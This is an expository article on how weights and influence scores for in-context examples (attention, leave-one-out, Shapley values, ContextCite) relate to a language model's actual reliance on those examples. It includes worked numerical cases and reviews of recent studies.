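# Do the weights on in-context examples show which examples a model relies on?

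## In-context examples, the weights attached to them, and what reliance means

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to carry out a task from worked examples in its input. A user writes a few inputs with their answers and adds a new input, and the model supplies the missing answer. Researchers can assign each example a number in several ways, and people often take a large number to mean that the model relied on that example. Whether that interpretation is justified depends on the kind of number and on what "relied" means.

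Here is a small prompt for sorting film reviews:

```
Review: A warm, funny film from start to finish.   Sentiment: positive
Review: Two hours I will never get back.           Sentiment: negative
Review: The cast is superb and so is the music.    Sentiment: positive
Review: The plot falls apart after ten minutes.    Sentiment: negative
Review: I would happily watch it again tomorrow.   Sentiment:
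```

The first four lines are in-context examples ("examples" below). Each pairs an input with its answer, called a label. The last line is the query. A language model continues the text, and a capable one writes "positive".

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this procedure at scale on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They typically gave it between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in its window of 2,048 tokens, the word pieces that a language model processes. They did not update the parameters, so the examples left the model itself unchanged and could affect its output only during the forward pass, which is one run of the calculation from input to output.

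### Attention, logits and loss

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, and in a transformer information moves between positions in the text through attention. The standard formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). For every position the model computes three lists of numbers: a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (The query vector shares only its name with the query at the end of the prompt. Every position has one.) An attention head is one of the many units that do the gathering. To collect information for a given position, the head compares that position's query vector *q* with the key vector *k* of each position *i* and turns the results into attention weights *a*:

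$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The dot product *q · k* is large when the two vectors point the same way, and dividing by the square root of their dimension *d_k* keeps it from growing too large. The rest of the left-hand formula is the softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Suppose four positions have scaled dot products of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, and the head's output is the sum of the four value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

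An attention weight therefore belongs to one position in one head, whereas an example in a language prompt covers many positions. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, or 9,216 heads, each with its own weights. Anyone who reports "the attention weight on example 3" has chosen which tokens, heads and layers to add up or average.

After the last layer, the model gives each possible next token a logit, a raw score that another softmax converts into a probability. The loss on a query is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. If the correct answer is "positive", the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 when the probability is 0.5.

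### Tabular foundation models

Much of the direct evidence comes from models that work on tables instead of text. A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. The user gives it a table in which only some rows have labels, and it predicts the missing labels with no further training. The labelled rows are its examples. TabPFN is a widely used family of these models. The first version took 1,000 rows, and the newest takes a million, with up to 6,000 columns (Prior Labs, *TabPFN-3.5*, 2026). Shaheen, Ma and colleagues, in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), believe that such models generalize largely by finding the relevant rows and aggregating them well. If so, it is natural to ask which rows the model used.

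These models also suit the question for practical reasons. With thousands of examples in the context, a researcher can compare a whole ranking of scores with a whole ranking of measured effects; four film reviews would be too few for this. The labels are classes or numbers, so the researcher doesn't have to separate the answer from its wording. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on the preceding version, describes a design that compresses each row into a single vector before the in-context step, so each position at that stage corresponds to one example. Prior Labs also pretrained that model only on synthetic data, so it has no stored facts about patients or loans to use instead of the examples, whereas a language model may well classify "superb" as praise without any example.

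A prediction takes one forward pass, so it is easy to delete a row and run the model again. By default, though, TabPFN-3.5 averages eight such passes over differently permuted copies of the table, so a single weight per row is already an average. The labelled rows also exchange information with one another before the query row draws on them.

### Three kinds of number called "weight"

The model computes the attention weights described above during the forward pass, anew for every query, and nobody assigns them to examples. Pretraining fixes the parameters that produce the query and key vectors, and the prompt determines the rest.

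Other weights multiply an example's share of the final answer. Sometimes an engineer builds them into the model. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last layer of a tabular model with a plain weighted average of the examples' labels:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i y_i$$

If three rows have the labels 1, 0 and 1 and the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the prediction is 0.7. The engineer chooses the form of the sum, and the model computes the weights. The two recent TabPFN versions also end their classification step with this kind of average, using attention weights as the *w*, so the first two kinds of number can be the same in a model's last step.

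In other cases the weights come from outside the model. Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Demonstration Ensembling for In-context Learning*, objected that writing the examples one after another leaves almost no control over how much each contributes. They ran a language model on separate groups of examples and combined the output probabilities, so that each group could be given a weight. *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial* (2023) also proposes reweighting the examples. A person or a training procedure sets such weights to improve predictions, not to describe the model.

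An analyst computes influence scores after the prediction, and the model never uses them. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) fits a simple linear model that predicts labels from a tabular model's internal representations of its rows. It then calculates how the linear model's loss on the query would change if one example counted slightly more. The scores can be negative and need not add up to a fixed total. They describe the linear model directly, and the tabular model only as far as the linear model behaves like it. A different method would give different scores for the same prediction.

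A weight of 0.4 on example 3 could mean that one attention head took 40% of its mixture from that example, that the example supplied 40% of the weighted vote for the answer, or that an estimated change in loss was 0.4. Only the second meaning directly concerns the answer, and even then the weight depends on the other examples.

### Reliance as a claim about interventions

Here, a model's reliance on an example means how its output would change if someone removed or altered that example. Reliance therefore depends on what the model would do in a different run from the one that produced the answer. The most direct way to check it is to delete the example, run the model again and record the change in the output or the loss, which is called the leave-one-out effect.

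The film prompt shows why an example's weight can't simply be treated as a measure of reliance. A modern language model would probably write "positive" with no examples at all. If so, deleting any one of the four changes very little, but the attention weights still add up to 1, and one of the four examples still has the largest share.

Anyone who claims that a model relies on an example also has to state what was changed to test this. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels of examples with random ones and found that performance barely dropped across 12 models, including GPT-3. By that test, the models hardly relied on the examples' labels. But examples also show the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of the answer, and deleting an example removes its share of that information. However, Qiu, Peng and colleagues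 (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, cite later experiments with altered labels in which larger models did infer new input–label mappings from the prompt.

Even once the intervention is settled, "relied on" can mean several things. An example is necessary if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if it gives the same answer on its own. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured both, though for parts of an input rather than worked examples. They asked eight Claude, GPT and Gemini configurations to match each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisors, and to name the three profile fields that mattered most. To test necessity, they changed one field and counted how often the recommendation changed. To test sufficiency, they kept one field, blanked out the other 17, and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same.

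The two measures ranked the named fields quite differently. Their rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was between 0.18 and 0.35 depending on the model. In a second task, scoring prompts for risk, it was between 0.38 and 0.87. The rankings are coarse because each answer has only three fields, so the exact figures call for some caution, but the most necessary item may not be the most sufficient one. The size of the change also mattered. In the risk task, replacing the model's top-named factor with something very different changed the score in about 71% of trials, compared with about 31% when the replacement was another expression of the same kind of risk.

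A third reading is average contribution, which is how much an example adds on average when it joins different subsets of the others. The Shapley value, the best-known version, averages over every order in which the examples could be added. Suppose two reviews in a prompt are near-copies, and either one is enough to produce the right answer. Each is then sufficient but not necessary, and each has an average contribution of one half. Whether the model relied on the first copy therefore depends on the reading.

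A small leave-one-out effect is therefore hard to interpret on its own. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule for sorting pieces of context by how much the answer's log-probability drops when each is removed. The rule classes a piece as already covered by the model's parameters if it accounts for less than an equal share of the total drop. That may often be correct, but a piece with a near-copy elsewhere in the prompt would show the same small drop.

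### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation such as "examples 3 and 7 mattered" can be convincing but false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately describes the process behind the model's prediction. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case.

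A list of the in-context examples most similar to the query looks sensible to almost any reader, whether or not the model used them. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They argue that if people already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. They also treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify, and this applies to models that average labels by design as much as to any other. Since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample, they recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing.

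More recently, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) requires a faithful set of scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes. The interventions must also be of a kind that occurred in training. Removing one of four examples leaves an ordinary prompt, but forcing some attention weights to zero in the middle of a run may put the model in a state that training never produced. A changed answer could then reflect damage more than reliance. Benihaddadene and colleagues use "faithful" more narrowly, to describe the rank correlation between a method's scores and the leave-one-out effects. That measure is workable, but it misses whatever leave-one-out misses, such as the two near-copies.

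### Relying on an example that does harm

A model relies on an example if the example changes its output, and the example is useful if it moves the output toward the correct answer. Only measuring usefulness requires knowing the correct answer. Qiu and colleagues define an example's utility as the expected error without it minus the expected error with it, so a negative utility means the example is harmful. The model still relies heavily on an example with a large negative utility.

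This often happens when the examples teach something false. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, built 3,500 test items around pseudoscientific rules in seven subjects, from physics to history. Each prompt contains a statement of the false rule, several examples that consistently follow it, and a question whose true answer differs from the one the rule implies. The researchers measured how often models gave the true answer, counting only responses that matched one of the two. In the base versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, deleting the examples raised this rate by 29.83 percentage points on average, compared with 7.53 for deleting only the statement of the rule. Because this experiment removes the examples, it measures reliance on them directly, but only as a group.

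Larger and newer models often followed the examples too. Of six frontier models in the September 2026 study, only GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real answer more than half the time (55.08%), and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 13.56% of the time. The prompts never tell the model to ignore the rule and only hint that it is, for example, somebody's personal theory, so following the examples is arguably a fair reading of the task. But even if the answers shouldn't count as wrong, the models still relied on the examples.

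Correct examples can also lower a model's accuracy. Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 film-review examples and replaced between a quarter and all of them with edited versions. In one, the opening "I can say" became "I can't say". They updated the labels to match the edits, so every example was still correct. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell across model families and sizes, in some cases below the same model's accuracy with no examples.

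## Measuring reliance by removing or altering examples

To measure how much a model relied on an example, a researcher has to choose which feature of the output to track and how to change the example before running the model again.

### What to measure

The most direct quantity to measure is the probability of the answer the model gave. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this probability to find the parts of a text that led a model to make a particular statement. It distinguishes these from the parts that support the statement. For example, a passage that the model misreads can lead it to make a statement that the passage doesn't support.

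If the correct answer is known, researchers can measure the loss on it instead of on the model's own answer. The two measures are equivalent when the model is right but can give opposite results when it is wrong, because the example that contributed most to the wrong answer may also have most increased the loss on the correct one.

Accuracy over many queries is a coarser target. Suppose that deleting example 3 lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.8. The log-probability falls by about 0.12, but the model still answers "positive", so its accuracy stays the same. Accuracy changes only when answers flip, so measuring an effect on it takes many queries. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* points out an advantage of accuracy, which is that correctness shows whether the model can do the task, whereas a change in likelihood reflects confidence in particular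 tokens.

*TraceICL* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the whole output distribution with and without an example. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It detects any change, including a shift from one wrong answer to another, but doesn't show whether the example helped.

These measurements are simplest when the researcher can read probabilities from the model. If the model samples text at random instead, two runs on the same prompt can differ, and *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that some of the guarantees behind Shapley values can then fail.

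### Deleting, replacing, relabelling and masking

Deleting an example is the usual intervention because it leaves an ordinary prompt. But it also shortens the prompt and moves up everything after the deleted example. In the film prompt, deleting example 3 leaves one positive review and two negative ones, while deleting example 4 puts a positive review next to the query. Either change could affect the model's prediction, because language models tend to favour labels that are common in the prompt or appear late in it. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, cite earlier evidence for both tendencies and sampled prompts with balanced labels to avoid the first.

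Removing one of four examples from a prompt also shortens the prompt and can shift the balance of labels, and these side effects may be as large as the effect under study. Removing one row from a table of a thousand barely changes either.

Replacing the example with a neutral one that has the same label keeps the number of examples and the balance of labels unchanged. But the result depends on the replacement, as it did in the financial-advice and risk tests by Pawar and colleagues, and it measures the difference between two examples. Replacement works well for testing a whole set of examples. In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a robot-control model that retrieves recorded demonstrations and uses them as context. They replaced the 20 demonstrations for each task with 20 from a different task. On the 12 tasks covered in the model's training, its success rate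 fell from 87.9% to 1.7%. The number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the model clearly depended on their content.

Flipping an example's label leaves its text intact and tests whether the model uses the pairing of input and answer. But it upsets the balance of labels more than deletion does, since flipping example 3 gives one positive review and three negative ones. Swapping the labels of a positive and a negative example keeps the balance but alters two examples. A flipped label also adds false information, so a large effect doesn't show that the model needed the correct label.

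The remaining option is to leave the example where it is and block attention to it. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, do this by degrees. They give each position *j* a masking value *m* between 0 and 1 and change the attention formula to

$$\text{output}_t = \frac{\sum_j (1-m_j)\exp(s_{tj})\,v_j}{\sum_j (1-m_j)\exp(s_{tj})}$$

Here *s* and *v* are the scaled dot products and value vectors of the standard formula, and the sums run over position *t* and everything before it. At *m* = 0 attention is unchanged. At *m* = 1 no head can attend to the position, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. The text keeps its length and every token keeps its place. However, as noted in the previous section, blocking attention can put a model in a state that never arose in training. Researchers also have no agreed way to reduce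 the influence of part of a prompt, as Liaw and colleagues point out, and their mathematical guarantees don't hold for every method.

### Masking the examples in Llama 3.3 70B

In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, 204 Ukrainian news texts to sort into seven topics. It got 58.3% right without examples and 55.9% with examples in the prompt. Ovcharov then kept the examples in the prompt but masked them by setting to zero, in all heads and layers, the attention to their tokens from the final token, where the model produces its answer. Accuracy rose to 59.3%.

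Ovcharov concludes that the content of the examples harms this model and that the longer prompt helps it slightly. But the differences are small, since the three percentages correspond to 119, 114 and 121 correct answers. The drop from adding examples was not statistically significant, and the supposed benefit of the longer prompt is a difference of two texts.

Ovcharov also notes that the masking was tested on only one model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and that the harm could come from the compression. In addition, the mask blocks only the direct route from the examples to the final token. The other query tokens could still attend to the examples, and the final token could attend to those query tokens. The 59.3% is therefore the accuracy without direct access to the examples, which may differ from the accuracy without any influence from them.

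In the same work, Ovcharov controlled for prompt length. Prompts with examples were five to eight times as long as prompts without, so he replaced the examples with random text of equal length and measured how far the model's internal representation moved. Random text produced 79% of the shift that real examples produced in Llama 3.3 70B, but only 14% in IBM's Granite 8B. Random text differs from examples in more than meaning, so the control doesn't cleanly separate the effect of length from that of content. Still, some of the difference between prompts with and without examples probably comes from length.

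### Leave-one-out

Once the target and the intervention are settled, the simplest score is the leave-one-out effect. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write it as

$$\text{LOO}_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{i\})$$

where *R* is the model's answer, *Q* the query, *C* the full set of examples and *C* \ {*i*} the set without example *i*. If deleting example 3 lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is about 0.41. A negative score means that the answer became more likely without the example.

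The calculation takes one run with the full prompt and one for each deleted example, so it takes five runs for the four film reviews and 10,001 for a table with 10,000 labelled rows. Each new query requires a new set of runs.

Researchers often treat the effect of removing or altering an example as the ground truth that other methods should match, because it follows directly from the definition of reliance. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses removal effects as training data, teaching a model to predict whether the answer would change if someone removed part of the input.

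Suppose a model answers 50% of queries correctly with no examples, 70% with example A alone, 60% with example B alone and 75% with both. Removing A from the pair lowers accuracy from 75% to 60%, so A's leave-one-out effect is 15 points. Removing B lowers it to 70%, so B's effect is 5 points.

Some work tests each example alone instead of removing it from the full set. *TraceICL* defines influence by removal, but to save time it estimates influence by comparing a prompt with only that example to a prompt with none. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) also scores an example by how much easier related tasks become when the model sees only that example. In the made-up case, testing each example alone gives A 20 points and B 10, which is more than either contributes when the other is present.

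Nguyen and Wong's results suggest that scoring examples one at a time can be misleading. They ranked seven ways of choosing good examples across all their models and tasks, with lower average ranks being better. Choosing the examples that did best alone had an average rank of 4.24, barely better than choosing at random (4.37), while their own method had an average rank of 2.96. For finding the worst examples, the single-example test did almost as well as their method (2.96 against 2.90). Examples that hurt performance alone seem to often hurt it when combined with others too, but examples that help alone may add little to a set.

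### Cheaper approximations to leave-one-out

Liu and colleagues developed AttriBoT, a set of shortcuts for calculating the effect of removing examples when prompts are long and models are large. One shortcut stores and reuses the key and value vectors for the text before the removed example. In a language model that processes text from left to right, a token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so deleting example 30 of 40 leaves the vectors for the first 29 unchanged. Reusing them halves the work in theory, but made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast in practice. The scores changed only through rounding.

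Another shortcut deletes whole groups first. For a document with ten paragraphs of five sentences each, the program removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the two with the largest effects, and then tests only the ten sentences in those two. That takes 20 deletions instead of 50, and the last ten use a much shorter text. It works if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. The correlation between that effect and that sum was 0.97 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. However, sentences in the discarded paragraphs never get their own scores, and the remaining sentences are scored in a shortened document instead of the original.

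Using a smaller model of the same family to score the large model's answer reduces computation the most. The smaller model's scores had a correlation with the large model's own scores of 0.94 when it had 8 billion parameters and 0.88 when it had 1 billion. The small model can also shortlist text spans for the large one to score. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten spans included 85% of those with exceptionally large effects in the large model, so the large model would not get to score the other 15%.

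Together these shortcuts can make the calculation over 300 times as fast. All the tests used questions about documents, where a few sentences usually contain the answer. Worked examples are different, and a small model may not rely on the same ones as a large model. Nguyen and Wong looked for examples that were among the most helpful or most harmful for all seven of their models, and found no more than four for any task. The overlap was greater among models from the same family. It would be sensible to check a small model's scores against a few exact deletions in the large one.

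Liaw and colleagues take a more mathematical route. Instead of removing pieces one by one, they calculate how the output would respond to slight masking of many pieces at once, in random combinations, and extrapolate to the full removal of each piece. To estimate every leave-one-out value with an error proportional to *ε*, they need on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

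evaluations, however many pieces the prompt contains. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do fundamentally better. The result depends on an assumption they call stability, roughly that the more complicated terms in the model's response to masking shrink quickly. Their only test used a model with 1 billion parameters and a prompt of 12 short passages, and they describe it as a proof of concept; at that size, deleting each passage in turn may well be faster. The values they estimate are also effects of masking, and deleting the same passage could have a different effect.

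### In-context influences

Leave-one-out concerns one fixed prompt. Nguyen and Wong wanted to know which examples in a large pool tend to help. They drew many random prompts of the same size from the pool, measured the accuracy of each on a validation set, and compared the prompts that contained a given example with those that didn't:

$$I(x_j) = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{S_i \ni x_j} f(S_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M-N_j}\sum_{S_i \not\ni x_j} f(S_i)$$

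*M* is the number of random prompts, *N* is the number of those that include example *x*, and *f* is the accuracy of a prompt. The idea comes from research on training data, where testing each subset requires training a new model. With in-context examples, it only requires running the existing model on a new prompt.

The method still requires many model runs. Each pool had 400 examples, each example appeared in at least 30 prompts on average, and the validation set had 200 queries. With 20 examples per prompt, that would mean at least 600 prompts, each run on all 200 queries, or at least 120,000 model runs. These runs are needed only once per task, and the scores can then be reused for any number of new queries.

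In the made-up case, if every prompt has exactly one example, A's influence is 70 − 60 = 10 points and B's is −10. Adding B always raised accuracy, but its influence is negative because the prompts have a fixed size, so including B means leaving out A. If the effects of examples add up, an example's influence equals its own effect minus the average effect of the others. An example with negative influence is therefore worse than its likely replacements, but not necessarily harmful.

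Nguyen and Wong built some prompts from the fifth of the example pool with the highest influence scores and others from the fifth with the lowest, then compared accuracy on new queries. Of the 36 gaps they list for four models and nine tasks, the largest was 16.3 percentage points, for LLaMA-13B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The median was about 2 points, and in six cases the high-influence examples did worse, by as much as 8.4 points. The scores were informative, but how informative depended on the model and the task.

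They also tested whether an example's position affects its influence. They put 100 examples into prompts of four, ran each group in all 24 possible orders on the model OPT-6.7B, and calculated a separate influence for every example in every position. Influences grew towards the end of the prompt, and the estimated absolute influence differed by 2% between the first and last positions. The scores also varied most in the last position. An example's measured influence can therefore partly reflect its position in the prompt.

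Later researchers have also used random subsets. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) tries to reduce computation by estimating the results of subsets without running the model on each one. The method is harder to apply in the robot study by Li, Zhao and colleagues, because a robot may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. For each task, they drew 60 random sets of five demonstrations from a pool of 20, made ten attempts with each set, and fitted a linear model to predict success based on which demonstrations the set included.

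The researchers then tested the model from new starting positions. Across 19 tasks, it succeeded in 66.4% of attempts with the five highest-scoring demonstrations and 43.8% with the five lowest. The five demonstrations that looked most like the current scene gave 55.7%, about the same as the 55.5% from random ones.

The individual scores were nevertheless very unreliable. When the researchers calculated them separately from two halves of the starting positions, the rank correlation between the halves averaged only 0.14. Averaged over five demonstrations and many tasks, the scores were good enough to pick a better set, and the best and worst sets differed by 22.6 points. That gap doesn't validate the ranking within each set, because the individual scores were too noisy to show with any confidence that demonstration 7 mattered more than demonstration 8.

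### Shapley values and DemoShapley

The Shapley value, an example's average contribution over all orders, avoids the choice of a single prompt size. *MeClear* (2026), which applies it to the stored memories of AI agents, gives the formula in a form equivalent to

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr]$$

*D* is the set of *n* examples, *S* is a subset without example *i*, and *V* is the measured result, such as accuracy. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the examples in *S* come before *i*. The made-up case has two orders. A adds 20 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 17.5. B's is 7.5. The two values add up to 25, the whole gain from no examples to both, while the leave-one-out effects add up to only 20.

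Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the result for every subset of the examples. Twenty examples have over a million subsets, and each one needs a full run over the validation queries. Researchers therefore sample random orders and add the examples one at a time, which takes *n* + 1 prompts per order for *n* examples. *TracLLM* (2025) argues that the estimates are poor unless many orders are sampled, which takes a very large amount of computation for long contexts. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared leave-one-out with Shapley values for choosing which parts of a context to keep. It found leave-one-out reasonable when computation is limited, but less accurate and robust.

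The formula assumes that a set of examples gives the same result in any order, but in a language model the order can change the answer. Sampling random orders averages this out, so the score describes the example across positions rather than in its actual position in the prompt.

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *DemoShapley*, adapted the sampling method to worked examples. They pick a random group of examples, put them in a random order, measure accuracy with no examples, and then add the examples one by one. After each step, they update the running average for the new example if accuracy changed by more than a set threshold. A variant gives more weight to effects measured in short prompts, which suits the usual case where a prompt has only a few examples.

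Xie and colleagues tested the scores by removing examples from a set of ten chosen at random. Performance fell sharply when they removed the five with the highest values and improved when they removed those with the lowest. They also gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, 16 film-review examples and tested it on classifying the sentiment of financial news. Its accuracy was 65.2% with examples chosen by DemoShapley, 62.2% with in-context influences, 59.4% with leave-one-out and 53.2% with random examples. On a second task, DemoShapley barely beat random examples, 56.8% to 56.2%. Adding too many examples could also lower performance, even when all of them had positive values. Each value is an average over many prompts, so an example may not have the same effect in a new prompt.

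In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) added 20 examples one at a time in many random orders, for eight models and eight datasets. Average accuracy rose smoothly and levelled off after about eight examples, but in single orders it kept rising and falling all the way to 20. They then scored each example by the average accuracy associated with it and built prompts from the best six. These prompts were less sensitive to order, but random examples gave higher accuracy, so a high average score was not enough to make an example a good choice. This test hardly refutes DemoShapley, since it involved one model and one dataset, and the score wasn't a true Shapley value because it didn't isolate the gain from each example.

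### ContextCite's linear surrogate

ContextCite goes back to a single answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues divide the context into sources, usually sentences, and delete random subsets of them, keeping each source with a probability of one half. After each deletion they record the probability *p* that the model would give its original answer. They then fit a linear surrogate, a simple formula that predicts the result from which sources were present:

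$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here *v* is 1 if source *i* was present and 0 if not, and the fitted coefficient *w* is the source's score. The left-hand side is the probability on the logit scale. This scale maps probabilities between 0 and 1 to the whole real line, so any value the linear formula produces corresponds to a valid probability.

They fit the formula with Lasso, a regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits cases where only a few sources matter. One of their contexts had 98 sentences, and 32 random deletions were enough to fit a surrogate that predicted the model's behaviour well, whereas leave-one-out would have taken 98. Two sentences accounted for most of that behaviour. According to a known result for Lasso, the number of deletions needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that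 matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

The 32 runs take about 32 times as much computation as producing the answer, though they can run in parallel and be reused to analyse other statements in the same answer. Using too few runs causes errors. *TokenShapley* (2025) tested ContextCite on finding the right entry in a long list. With 8 random deletions, ContextCite identified the correct source about 83% of the time for Llama 3 and 81% for Mistral, and with 64 it was always right. ContextCite also needs the model's output probabilities, as *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) points out, so it doesn't work with services that return only text.

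Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when several sources contain the same information, and they suggest checking it on deletions that weren't used to fit it. They also describe a subtler problem, in which a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that the person is 34. Deleting the source may not affect the second statement, because it follows from the first, which is already in the answer. The same could happen when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a label.

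*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compared the scores for the same passages before and after training a model on some of the information they contained. For Llama 3 8B, the two rankings agreed at only 0.36 to 0.43 for ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The paper treats this as a fault in the methods and calls the scores unfaithful, because the passages still support the answer. But if reliance means what would change without a passage, the scores should fall once the model has learned the information elsewhere. The disagreement is about what the scores should measure, and removal scores are unsuitable for finding supporting evidence.

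### For this query, or on average

As their developers used them, AttriBoT's leave-one-out scores and ContextCite's coefficients describe one answer to one query. In-context influences and DemoShapley values describe accuracy over a validation set, so a high score means that an example tends to help with the task. The difference comes from what is being measured rather than from the formula, since a Shapley value can also describe a single query, and *TraceICL* averages leave-one-out effects over many queries.

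The scores also differ in which other examples are in the prompt during the test. Leave-one-out keeps all of them, ContextCite keeps about half on average, and the Shapley value uses sets of every size, from none to all. In-context influences use other examples drawn at random from the pool, most of which may never have been in the prompt that produced the answer. A claim that the model relied on examples 3 and 7 for a particular answer requires a test with the same query and prompt, and leave-one-out is the natural first test. A high influence for example 3 across the task is only indirect evidence that the model relied on it for that answer.

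For short prompts, a researcher can run the model on every subset of the examples and calculate the leave-one-out effects, the Shapley values and the linear surrogate from the same results. Five examples in a fixed order, for instance, have only 32 subsets.

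## Redundant examples and examples that work only together

Two examples allow only four prompts: neither example, the first alone, the second alone, or both. A researcher can run all four and still have no single correct list of weights, as two made-up cases show.

In the first case, the query is "Peru" and the examples are "France: Paris" (A) and "Japan: Tokyo" (B). Without examples, the model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.5, since the answer could just as well be a continent or a language. Either example alone shows that the task is to name the capital and raises the probability to 0.9. Adding the other example leaves it at 0.9.

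In the second case, the query is 7 and the examples are "3: 6" (A) and "5: 10" (B). A alone fits either doubling or adding 3, and B alone fits either doubling or adding 5. Suppose the probability of 14 is 0.5 with no examples or only one, and 0.9 with both.

| | Capitals (either is enough) | Doubling (only both work) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with no examples | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability with A only | 0.9 | 0.5 |
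| Probability with B only | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability with A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out effects of A and B | 0 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Slopes of a linear surrogate | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 |

The leave-one-out effects here are differences in probability. In the capitals case, both effects are zero, although the two examples together raised the probability by 0.4. In the doubling case, the effects add up to 0.8, twice the actual gain.

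The Shapley value for A is the average of what A adds when it comes first and when it comes second. In the capitals case, A adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. In the doubling case the reverse is true, so the Shapley value is 0.2 in both cases. The surrogate here has no penalty and weights all four prompts equally, so its slope for A is the average probability with A minus the average without it. That is 0.9 − 0.7 for capitals and 0.7 − 0.5 for doubling, which is also 0.2 in both cases.

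So leave-one-out misses reliance on redundant examples, and the averaged scores don't distinguish cases where either example is enough from cases where both are needed. ContextCite's logit scale and Lasso penalty would change the size of the slopes, but the slopes would still be the same in both cases. They would also be the same if each example independently tripled the odds of the right answer, giving probabilities of 0.5 with neither example, 0.75 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. The effects were close to independent in one answer that Cohen-Wang and colleagues analysed, where removing two important sentences together had about the same effect on the logit scale as the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

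The size of the surrogate's errors doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because the surrogate is off by 0.1 on every prompt in both. The errors differ only in direction. With both examples present, the surrogate's prediction is too high for capitals (1.0) and too low for doubling (0.8).

Each of these scores is calculated correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with a product of two features, which equals 1 only when both features equal 1. If both features start at zero, the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's slope between a starting point and the actual input, gives all the credit to the second feature if the first starts at 1. Likewise, someone who treats "3: 6" as a fixed part of the prompt will attribute the whole gain to "5: 10".

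### Copies in real documents

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often redundancy hides reliance when models answer questions about long documents. A company report, for example, may give the same number in a chart, a paragraph and a summary. The researchers gave four models six pages at a time and masked places that contained the fact needed for the answer. When the fact had a copy, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct after the researchers masked the location listed in the benchmark, compared with 20–53% after they masked every known copy.

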